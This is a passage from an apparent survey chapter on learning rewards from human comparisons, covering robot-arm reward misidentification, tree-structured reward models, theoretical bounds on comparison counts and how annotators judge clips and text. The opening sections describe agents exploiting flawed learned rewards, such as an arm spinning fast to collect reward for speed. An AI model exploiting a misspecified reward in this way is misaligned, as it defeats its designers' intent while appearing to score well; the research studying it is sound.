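Giving the reward model every available measurement and relying on comparisons to identify which ones matter can fail. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural reward models for three simulated robot-arm tasks on 52,326 error-free comparisons each. The models' inputs included all the information needed to determine the true reward, along with measurements unrelated to it.

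| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed because the agent found behaviour that the reward model rated far too highly, not because the reinforcement learning algorithm was weak. In the reaching task, the failing policy had an average return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

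In that task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed had nothing to do with the true reward, but in the training data, the arm tended to move slightly faster in good states. The reward model therefore gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its accuracy on that data, which contained no extreme speeds. But the agent learned to move far faster than anything in the data, so even a small weight produced a large reward. The delivery robot's ten pointless turns are the same kind of failure.

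Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues put more of them back. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the main problem was a relevant feature in the wrong form. The reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a number that could be positive or negative. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so a lower number was usually better. The model learned to reward low numbers rather than numbers close to zero, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

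Leaving out a relevant feature was even worse. When the reward model's inputs included all the relevant features, one version of the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time. Without information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without that information. It failed because the reward model could not learn from those inputs that spilling was bad.

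In the scratching task, a successful scratch means touching the right spot, moving far enough from the last point of contact, and not pressing too hard. The reward model had all these measurements, but it did not learn to combine them when given more data, a larger network or only the relevant inputs. Adding a single feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully improved performance dramatically. However, that feature already contains most of what the model was supposed to learn, and someone has to know how to write it.

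The 52,326 comparisons are exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the models had probably seen much less behaviour than that number suggests. Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons in advance. With the 2017 method, the annotator would have seen the spinning arm during training and could have rejected it. High accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data is still poor evidence that a reward is safe to maximise. In some of their experiments with imperfect annotators, models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

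### Reward models that people can read

A person who could read the reward model might notice a reward for spinning before the agent exploited it. Neural networks are difficult to read, so Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, proposed using a decision tree instead. Each branch tests a simple condition, such as whether the robot is within 30 cm of a person. These tests assign every step of a trajectory to a leaf, and each leaf has a fixed reward. The features of a trajectory are the number of steps it spends in each leaf, so the algorithm creates its own features by choosing where to branch.

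The method has four stages:

1. Estimate a utility for each whole trajectory from the comparisons.
2. Divide each utility by the trajectory's number of steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these values over all the steps in the leaf.
3. Add the branch that most improves the fit, and repeat.
4. Remove branches that do not improve the predictions enough to justify the extra size.

Suppose two crossings of 20 steps each have utilities of −40 and −10, or −2 and −0.5 per step. The first spends 8 steps within 30 cm of a person and the second spends 2. The leaf for those steps gets a reward of (8 × −2 + 2 × −0.5) / 10 = −1.7. The other leaf contains the remaining 12 and 18 steps, and its reward is −1.1. Steps close to people get a lower reward even though nobody judged any single step.

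*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) applied an improved version to a simulated fast jet. Aerospace engineers helped define 30 features, such as altitude, roll angle and distance to a second aircraft. The simulated annotators used only 3 of them for following the other aircraft, 4 for chasing it and 13 for landing. The algorithm had to identify these features from 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories.

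The table shows how much performance each reward model lost compared with the true reward, where 0 means no loss and 1 means doing no better than a random policy. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees were readable but did slightly worse. The neural networks also received 30 features, most of them irrelevant, with almost no loss in performance. One likely reason they did so much better than the networks in the robot-arm experiments is that the simulated annotator compared each new flight with about five earlier ones. If the agent began to exploit a false feature, the next answers could correct it. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

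Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. The hidden reward favoured staying 20 units from the other aircraft, keeping it in view and flying upright, with a large penalty below an altitude of 50. The tree used all four relevant features and captured the altitude limit, which the agent broke in only 8 of 500 flights. It did not capture the ideal distance, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used some irrelevant features, including the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other. That feature may have helped, because it rewarded the agent for closing the gap before it had arrived.

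They could also trace each reward back to the comparisons behind it. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four flights. Forty-nine comparisons paired one of these flights with a flight that visited the neighbouring leaf but stayed above the limit, and the annotator preferred the higher flight every time. Another leaf had a high reward based on a single step of one good flight, although the aircraft was far from its target at the time. An engineer could spot this mistake and ask for more comparisons.

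Reading the tree would help with the delivery robot too. The designer would see that the reward rises with the number of sharp turns and would suspect something was wrong. She would still have to work out that the missing feature was distance. The aircraft experiments did not test the case of a missing feature, because the simulated annotators' preferences depended only on the 30 listed features.

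### Features learned before anyone states a preference

An algorithm can also learn features from recorded behaviour without any rewards or comparisons. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind OPRIDE, call their version FB-PbRL in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. For each simulated robot, they used 5 million recorded steps from a program that seeks out unfamiliar states.

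The algorithm trains two neural networks on the recordings. The backward network converts a state into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, which are the state's features. The forward network converts the agent's current state and action, together with a task, into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the results estimates how often the agent will later visit the state given to the backward network, with visits further in the future counting less. The features therefore capture what matters for predicting where the agent will go. The algorithm also learns a policy for every possible task, where a task is a list of weights for the features.

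A reward is then a weighted sum of features, the linear form researchers used before 2017. Once the comparisons determine the weights, a policy for those weights already exists. The full method also adjusts the features and the policy to fit the comparisons.

The table shows average scores after 2,000 simulated comparisons, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Task group | Best earlier method | FB-PbRL, features fixed | FB-PbRL, features adjusted |
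|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Finding a goal in a four-room maze | 337 | 69 | 571 |

In a related experiment with the four-legged robot, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. Determining each weight takes about six perfect answers, so 200 answers are too few to determine hundreds of weights. But the algorithm only needs enough answers to identify a good policy among those it has already learned.

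The results in the maze depended on the recordings. The recorded agent always started in the top-left room and rarely reached the bottom-right room. With adjusted features, FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room but only 6 when it was in the bottom-right room, where one of the earlier methods scored 78.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether a weighted sum of the pretrained features could reproduce the true rewards. The errors were very small for every robot, and smallest in the maze. The maze result is less reassuring than it seems because the reward there is extremely sparse, so a formula that predicted almost no reward anywhere would also have a small average error. The test also used states from the same recordings, so it covered little of the room where the method failed.

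Yang and colleagues had 100 human comparisons for turning a pen in a robot hand and 200 for pressing a button. FB-PbRL scored higher than the best competing method on one set of pen recordings (89 against 75), lower on the other (70 against 76) and about the same on the button task. In the two pen sets, 55% and 60% of the human answers contradicted the true reward. They treat these answers as noise, but people who judged the pen by something the reward leaves out would produce the same figures, just as the annotator who cared about distance seemed to answer at random. Either way, answers that mostly contradict the reward can hardly explain the high scores, so much of the success probably comes from the recordings.

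Pretraining saves the designer from writing formulas for the features, but learning still depends on a suitable feature space. The features can represent only what the sensors measure and what happens in the recordings, and in most of these experiments the input was already a short list of positions and speeds. If the delivery robot's recordings all come from an empty building, predicting its movements requires no information about people. Adjusting the features to the comparisons could add distance to people later, if the robot can sense where people are and the crossings shown to the annotator include them.

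## 2020 to 2026: what theory says about the number of comparisons

The counts so far come from experiments, so they depend on the task, the tuning and the simulated annotator. If an algorithm took 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer, that does not show whether a better one could have learned it from 250. Since 2020, researchers have proved guarantees about the number of comparisons that hold for whole classes of problems, and in a few cases they have proved that no algorithm can do much better.

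### What a bound is

A sample-complexity bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, using at most N comparisons. N is a formula that depends on ε, δ and the size of the problem. A lower bound means that, for any algorithm, some problem in the class requires at least N comparisons. If the two formulas match, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The formulas usually leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the number of comparisons grows but are a poor guide to how many to plan for.

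Preference-based reinforcement learning takes an annotator's time for comparisons, a robot's time for trajectories, and computing time. An algorithm can need little of one and an impractical amount of another. For example, some algorithms need few comparisons in theory but would have to search through every possible policy to choose the next comparison.

### Working backwards, one state at a time

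*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees that hold after a finite number of comparisons. Its environment has S states and A actions, and each trajectory lasts H steps. Every step has a hidden reward, and the best policy's average return is at most 1. The annotator compares two trajectories, either whole or from some step onward.

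Such comparisons are harder to use than a reward after every step. An ordinary algorithm estimates the value of a state by adding the reward it has just received to the estimated value of the next state. Comparisons give it no reward to add. An answer shows only which total is probably larger, and the answer would not change if every reward went up by the same amount.

Xu and colleagues therefore built their algorithm on a dueling bandit method, a procedure that finds the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons:

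1. In each state that can occur at the last step, use the dueling bandit method to find the best action.
2. Move back one step. In each state there, try every action, follow it with the actions already chosen for later steps, and compare the resulting trajectories to find the best action.
3. Repeat until the first step.

The two trajectories in each comparison start from the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any consistent difference between them must come from that action.

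The cost follows from how errors add up. Over H steps, the total error stays below ε if each choice is accurate to about ε/H. A good dueling bandit method needs about A / (ε/H)² comparisons for this in each state, so the total is roughly

comparisons = H² × S × A / ε²,

multiplied by a logarithm of S/δ. The lower bound is S × A / ε², so at most a factor of H² and the logarithm separate this algorithm from the best possible one.

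This version needs a simulator that can start in any state. Without one, the agent must reach each state itself, and Xu and colleagues give it an artificial reward of 1 for getting there. Their first method for doing this keeps the number of comparisons the same but takes many more steps in the environment, while their second takes fewer steps than the first but needs more comparisons. With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the main terms of the formulas give the second method about 100 times fewer steps and 10 times more comparisons. When a person answers the questions, the first method will usually be better.

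These formulas can greatly overestimate the number of comparisons needed for an easy problem. In one experiment, an agent crossed a 4-by-4 grid by moving right or down, collecting hidden rewards of 1/3. Finding the best route requires an accuracy of about 1/3. With 16 states, 2 actions and 6 steps, the formula gives 10,400 comparisons for that accuracy, even without the logarithm. The largest budget in the experiment was about 120 trajectories, enough for at most 60 comparisons. The algorithm almost always found the best route when the simulated annotator rarely made mistakes.

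The guarantee also assumes that a policy with a higher average return than another wins more than half of their comparisons, by a margin proportional to the difference in average return. This rules out cycles like the one among the three dice, but it can fail when the annotator reliably notices small differences. Suppose one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its trajectories and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average return, yet an annotator who never makes mistakes prefers it only 10% of the time. If she instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with the returns as utilities, the first policy wins 52% of the time, because she is almost guessing when the returns are 0 and 0.01.

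### A known list of features

A separate set of comparisons for every state is out of the question for a robot with a camera. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the usual alternative before 2017, a linear utility function with known features. They had language models in mind, where the features are the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. The algorithm fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the comparisons cover every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

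error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² × n)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted difference in utility, over the pairs in the data.
- d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons.
- δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
- C is a constant that does not depend on the problem.
- γ reflects how much the answers reveal about the size of a difference in utility. It equals 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L and B are the greatest lengths allowed for the list of features and the list of weights.

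With δ = 5%, log(1/δ) is 3. Leaving out C and γ, which stay the same, the formula gives:

| Features | Comparisons | √((d + 3) / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.076 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features raises the error by a third, and bringing it back to 0.114 would take about 1,770 comparisons. Reducing the error therefore takes many more comparisons here than in the halving argument, where one more perfect answer per feature was enough to halve it.

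The factor γ can matter more than either. It falls from 0.197 when L × B is 1 to 0.0066 when L × B is 5, and the same guarantee then requires almost 900 times as many comparisons. When utilities can be that far apart, one option may win nearly every time, which makes its margin hard to estimate.

The same kind of bound holds for whole trajectories, with the features added up over all the steps. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. For any algorithm, the gap between the policy's average return and the best possible is, in the worst case, at least a constant times √(d/n).

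### Directions that the data leave out

The error in this formula is an average over the pairs in the data, so it can be small even when one of the weights is badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's crossings differ in time in every comparison, but in distance from people in only one out of 100. The error in the weight on distance can then be ten times as large as if every pair had differed in distance, and making up for this takes 100 times as many comparisons. If no pair differs in distance, no number of answers will determine that weight. The answers also cannot separate the weights of features that always change together, such as time and distance if slower crossings always keep further away from people.

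This is dangerous when an algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated utility, because that estimate may be very uncertain. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which this approach has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it uses.

In a simpler example, route A has a utility of 1, and routes B and C have a utility of 0. The data contain 999 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the best-fitting utility for C is higher than A's, and the robot takes route C. Adding any number of extra comparisons of A with B would not correct this.

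Zhu and colleagues' cautious algorithm avoids the mistake:

1. Find the weights that fit the answers best.
2. Keep all the weights that are close enough to these, according to the error bound, to be the true ones.
3. For each policy, find the lowest utility that any of the remaining weights give it, measured against a reference point such as the most common features in the data.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest utility is highest.

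A is certain to be better than B, the reference point, by nearly 1. C might be much better or much worse than B, so the robot takes route A. In the problem with four actions, the cautious algorithm's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

With caution, the comparisons also need to cover only the directions that matter for the best policy, rather than every direction. If they do not cover the best policy, the algorithm can still find a policy nearly as good as any other that they cover well.

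The robot arm that learned to spin had found behaviour that its comparisons did not cover, but the proof does not extend to its neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. Developers of language models commonly penalise a policy for moving too far from the original model, which has a similar effect. The theory gives a reason for the penalty but does not guarantee that it is large enough.

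### Features computed from an imperfect model

The results so far assume exact features. Often the robot cannot observe everything that matters, such as whether a person behind a shelf is about to step out, and has to estimate it with a model of its surroundings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proved an error bound for features computed from such estimates. One part of the error shrinks with √(d/n), as before. The rest depends on how accurate the estimates are, and more comparisons do not directly reduce it.

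For small errors, this second part grows with the square root of the estimation error, so halving this part means cutting the estimation error to a quarter. If the estimation error is 0.01, having too few comparisons stops being the main problem after on the order of 100 comparisons, multiplied by factors that depend on the task. This is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might not get stuck at the same level. But it fits the earlier experiments, in which more answers could not make up for bad features.

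### Rewards without a fixed formula

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the linear formula. Their algorithm receives a large class of candidate reward functions, which could be neural networks, and a class of candidate value functions, which estimate future return. It chooses a reward and a value function together, favouring pairs that promise a high return and still fit the answers. In each round it asks H questions. For each one, the agent follows the new policy for some number of steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, and the annotator compares the result with a trajectory that followed the reference policy throughout. The number of comparisons is at most about

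C × H³ × log N / ε².

Here C is the coverability of the environment, which measures how widely the behaviour of different policies is spread. If eight policies each lead to a different situation with certainty, C is 8, because a single fixed mixture can give each situation only a one-eighth share. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the classes. For functions with d parameters, log N is roughly proportional to d, so the size of the class plays the same role as the number of features did before.

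Fixed features are not needed, but the classes must contain close approximations of the true reward, the true values, and every result the algorithm can get by updating a candidate value function by one step. These approximations may need to be very close. If they are off by 0.001 at each step, with C = 8 and H = 10, the formula allows an extra shortfall of 8 × 10² × 0.001 = 0.8 on a scale where the best possible return is 1. More comparisons do not reduce this extra shortfall.

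Chen and colleagues' method also has to choose the reward and the values together, an optimisation problem they describe as computationally inefficient. They show that a simpler approach, fitting the reward first and then exploring on the basis of it, can fail completely. In the worst case, the agent gets trapped in a region where it collects no useful data, so no number of samples is enough. Many practical systems fit the reward separately. The proof shows that their success depends on something the theory does not cover, not that they fail on ordinary tasks.

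Chen and colleagues also showed how much harder learning can become when the agent sees only totals. In environments with low coverability, their bound for totals is within a factor of about H of a standard bound for rewards at every step. But they constructed two-step problems in which the gap is exponential, even though the agent knows the effects of all its actions. In these problems, about d²/ε² trajectories are enough with a reward at each step, where d is the number of features, but the number needed with totals alone grows exponentially in d. Going from 10 to 20 features multiplies the figure for step rewards by 4 and squares the lower bound for totals. The proof covers numerical totals, but a comparison generally carries less information than the two totals, so it is unlikely to make these problems easier.

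### Smooth rewards and one answer per episode

A kernel is a formula for how similar two situations are. Assuming the reward is smooth with respect to a known kernel amounts to having an infinite list of features whose importance falls off at a known rate. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) studied this case in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, with one comparison per episode. The agent runs two policies from the same starting state and learns only which trajectory the annotator prefers. To explore, it adds random noise to its estimated reward, with more noise where it has learned little from earlier comparisons.

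The bound is on regret, the total shortfall over all K episodes. It grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in K, which makes it the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee for this setting. The guarantee requires someone to choose the right kernel, and the effects of the agent's actions have to be smooth in the same sense as the reward.

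It also takes many more comparisons. In the main term of the bound, the average shortfall falls in proportion to

K^(−a), with a = (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)).

The number β is the rate at which the features lose importance. For the common Matérn family of kernels, it equals 1 + 2ν/m, where ν is the smoothness and m is the number of measurements that describe a state and action. With ν = 2.5, the formula gives the following:

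| Class of rewards | Increase in comparisons that halves the guaranteed shortfall |
|---|---|
| Known finite list of features | 4 times |
| Kernel, 2 measurements | 33 times |
| Kernel, 5 measurements | 4,096 times |
| Kernel, 10 measurements | about a billion times |

A finite list has the same d features at any level of accuracy. With a kernel, greater accuracy brings in features that were previously too unimportant to matter, and more of them appear as the number of measurements grows. With ten measurements, the guarantee is useless in practice. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve the rate, so the table may reflect the current proof more than the problem itself.

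### Several imperfect annotators

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let M annotators judge the same pair of trajectories in each of K episodes. They measure each annotator against an ideal one whose answers follow the true goal. If the ideal annotator would prefer the first trajectory with probability 70% and a real one does so with probability 65%, the deviation is 0.05. The sum of these deviations over all the episodes may be at most ω for each annotator. Leaving out constants and the number of features, the regret from learning the preferences is

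√(K/M) + ω.

For 10,000 episodes, this gives:

| Annotators | Regret if ω = 10 | Regret if ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 150 |
| 16 | 35 | 125 |
| 100 | 20 | 110 |

More annotators average out random mistakes, but not shared bias. Even ω = 100, an average deviation of only one percentage point per comparison, outweighs almost all the benefit that extra annotators could bring. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid either term.

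Simply pooling the answers can lead to much higher regret, on the order of ω × √K. For ω = 10, that is 1,000 instead of 60. The bias enters the fitted utility, and because the algorithm allows only for random noise, it assigns high confidence to the wrong estimate and keeps acting on it. Shi and colleagues prevent this by giving less weight to answers about trajectories where the model was still very uncertain, which is where a biased answer can do the most damage.

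One version of their result keeps a fixed list of features. Another allows general classes of rewards and replaces the number of features with measures of the size of the class. Both include a further term for the shortfall from having to learn how the environment responds to actions. Extra annotators do not reduce this term, because they all watch the same two trajectories in each episode. They reduce the number of trajectories needed, but not the number of answers. Four annotators over 10,000 episodes give 40,000 answers, and the part of the average shortfall due to random mistakes is 1/√40,000, the same as for one annotator over 40,000 episodes.

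The analysis treats every disagreement as a deviation from a single ideal, so if two annotators want different things, at least one of them counts as wrong. It also assumes, as the other bounds here do, that a hidden utility ranks every pair, which excludes annotators who may decline to rank.

### Why larger classes need more answers

Counting the possible answers shows that some of the comparisons are unavoidable. Ten answers with two options each have at most 1,024 possible combinations, so an algorithm that learns about the goal only from them can choose between at most 1,024 policies. If a class contains a million rewards that each require a different policy, the algorithm needs at least 20 answers, however well it chooses its questions. For weighted features, this is the halving argument again, and the minimum number of answers rises roughly in proportion to the number of features.

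When answers are noisy, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given shortfall in the worst case also grows in proportion to d. Zhu and colleagues proved this lower bound for comparisons collected in advance, and Shi and colleagues proved one for an agent that chooses which policies to try. For linear rewards, then, the need for either many preferences or a small feature space follows from the size of the class of rewards, not from a defect in the 2017 algorithms.

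The evidence is weaker for kernels and general classes. The upper bounds grow with the size of the class, but these papers do not prove that the number of comparisons needed must grow as fast. For the neural networks that researchers train in practice, the theory only suggests a similar pattern. The number of weights is a poor measure of the size of such a class, as the robot reward models of 2017 showed, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate its effective size.

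None of the proofs requires a person to write down the features. A small class lowers the number of comparisons needed if it contains a good approximation of what the annotator wants, whether the class comes from an engineer, pretraining on recorded behaviour or earlier tasks. It may not be possible to tell from the comparisons alone whether the class contains such an approximation.

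## 2019 to 2026: what comparisons ask of people, from robots to language models

The bounds are on the number of answers, but a person can take four seconds or seven minutes to give one, and may answer differently if asked again. Both speed and consistency depend on what the person has to compare.

### Comparing robot videos

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 people teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. On average, people gave 8.7 comparisons or 14 ratings a minute. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

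The running and swimming robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better, given the same amount of human time. Participants found comparisons more demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. A rating can also show that both clips are bad, which a comparison cannot. But ratings of "good" and "bad" give little information once nearly every clip is good. When one of the researchers rated the running robot on scales of two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight, though each scale was tested in only three runs.

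In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. Each judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats, without knowing how many repeats there were. Half saw only the two videos and a progress bar. The others could also jump to key moments such as collisions, saw how unusual each movement was, and got a reminder to rest after contradicting themselves.

| Interface | Time per pair | Same answer on repeats |
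|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.7 seconds | 79% |
| With extra help | 16.3 seconds | 89% |

Both groups were about equally confident, so people using the plain interface apparently did not realise how inconsistent they were. Both groups also took less time per pair as they got used to the task, though those with extra help slowed slightly at the end.

If every answer is equally likely to be wrong and there are no ties, the 79% agreement with the plain interface implies that 12% of answers are wrong, and the 89% agreement with the extra help implies 6%. Each answer then carries 0.47 bits of information with the plain interface and 0.68 with the extra help, or 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute. The extra help therefore reduces the number of questions needed but hardly changes the total time.

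Showing several behaviours at once may save time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts worked for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. They gave 86.7% more preferences when they could compare groups of behaviours, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. Policies trained with the group interface were better in seven of ten sessions, but chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in six.

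### What people judge in a clip

To calculate an error rate, researchers usually treat the clip with the higher total reward as the right answer, but people do not always agree. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it to help with close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Displaying the totals also makes the experiment a weaker test of learning without a known reward.

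Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. When nothing in the environment is random,

regret = best possible return from the start − (rewards in the segment + best possible return from the end).

The regret model puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the segment with less regret is more likely to win.

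Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the door, 5 points for brushing a chair and 50 for hitting a person. An annotator compares two clips, each three seconds long:

- In clip 1, the robot drives towards a person until it can no longer stop. The clip ends just before the collision.
- In clip 2, the robot is already so close to a person that brushing a chair is the best way out. It brushes the chair and gets clear.

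| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | −10 | −15 |
| Rewards in the clip | −3 | −8 |
| Best possible return from the end | −57 | −7 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

Clip 1's rewards add up to 5 points more than clip 2's, so the usual model gives clip 1 a 99% chance of being preferred. The regret model predicts with near certainty that people will prefer clip 2, and most people probably would. Knox and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car heading for a brick wall.

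In a random environment, the regret model evaluates segments by the quality of their decisions rather than by luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. Comparisons based on regret can also determine the reward's zero point, which comparisons based on summed rewards leave open, because adding a constant that changes the best policy also changes the segments' regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

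They tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people recruited online. Participants first learned the rewards of a delivery game, in dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person actually gave. Regret described the answers better, but still left most of people's behaviour unexplained. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few answers, though both models succeeded with large training sets.

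The regret model assumes that the annotator can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is doubtful when the agent is better at the task than she is. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The annotator wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes that she does too, will infer that she values something on the left.

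Their alternative adds the rewards in the clip to the annotator's estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns her goal and her expectations as two separate functions, so a false belief need not distort the learned goal. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that people can imagine how a clip will continue without knowing the best possible behaviour.

Agents have learned a lot from reward models that assume people compare summed reward, even if that assumption describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses what happens if annotators instead judge each decision by how much worse it is than the best one. A reward model fitted to their answers then learns these differences, which are mistakenly treated as rewards. An agent can still learn from such scores, perhaps faster, because they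 give credit for a good decision before it leads to reward. This would fit the racing agent of 2017, which learned from people who gave it credit for catching up with other cars. But the best decision depends on the surroundings, so these scores may mislead an agent in a new environment.

### Training annotators to fit the model

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model rather than change the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to get some participants to judge by summed reward and others by regret, and compared both groups with people who had no such guidance.

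| Method | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first method requires knowing the reward in advance, so it only shows what is possible. The last changes only the wording of the question, which takes almost no extra effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by summed reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, which one reflected better decision-making.

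Fatigue may explain why regret training did not carry over to the new game. Participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because even untrained people's answers fitted regret better than the answers of those trained to add up rewards fitted summed reward.

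Answers that fit a preference model better do not always produce a better reward function. People who had learned to add up rewards did so more faithfully, but in the original game the algorithm learned less from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed rewards leave out. In a later test with random events, they asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to make them consider where each path led. The answers shifted significantly towards the regret model, although the researchers were aiming for a different one. The groups were small, and everyone knew the true reward function, so the effect on annotators with goals of their own is uncertain.

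### Comparing text

Comparing stories takes much longer than comparing two-second clips. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. At the slower pace, 60 comparisons take seven hours, in which the 2017 contractors could have made about 7,000. Speed alone was not a sign of carelessness, since the fastest annotator was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. Leaving out this person's answers changed the overall results by less than two percentage points.

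Agreement is modest even among carefully selected annotators. In *HREF* (2024), 16 people who had passed a test on easy pairs compared answers to written instructions. They agreed 67% of the time on average, ranging from 60% to 74% by type of task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, more often on law and science than on art and daily life.

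Many of these disagreements are about whether there is a difference at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

Different people may simply want different things, but that cannot explain why someone disagrees with herself. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal details and the other did not. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons:

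| First answer | Preferred the same side again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 74% |
| Slightly better | 59% |
| All | 68% |

With 29 repeats in the "slightly better" group, 59% is hard to distinguish from a coin toss.

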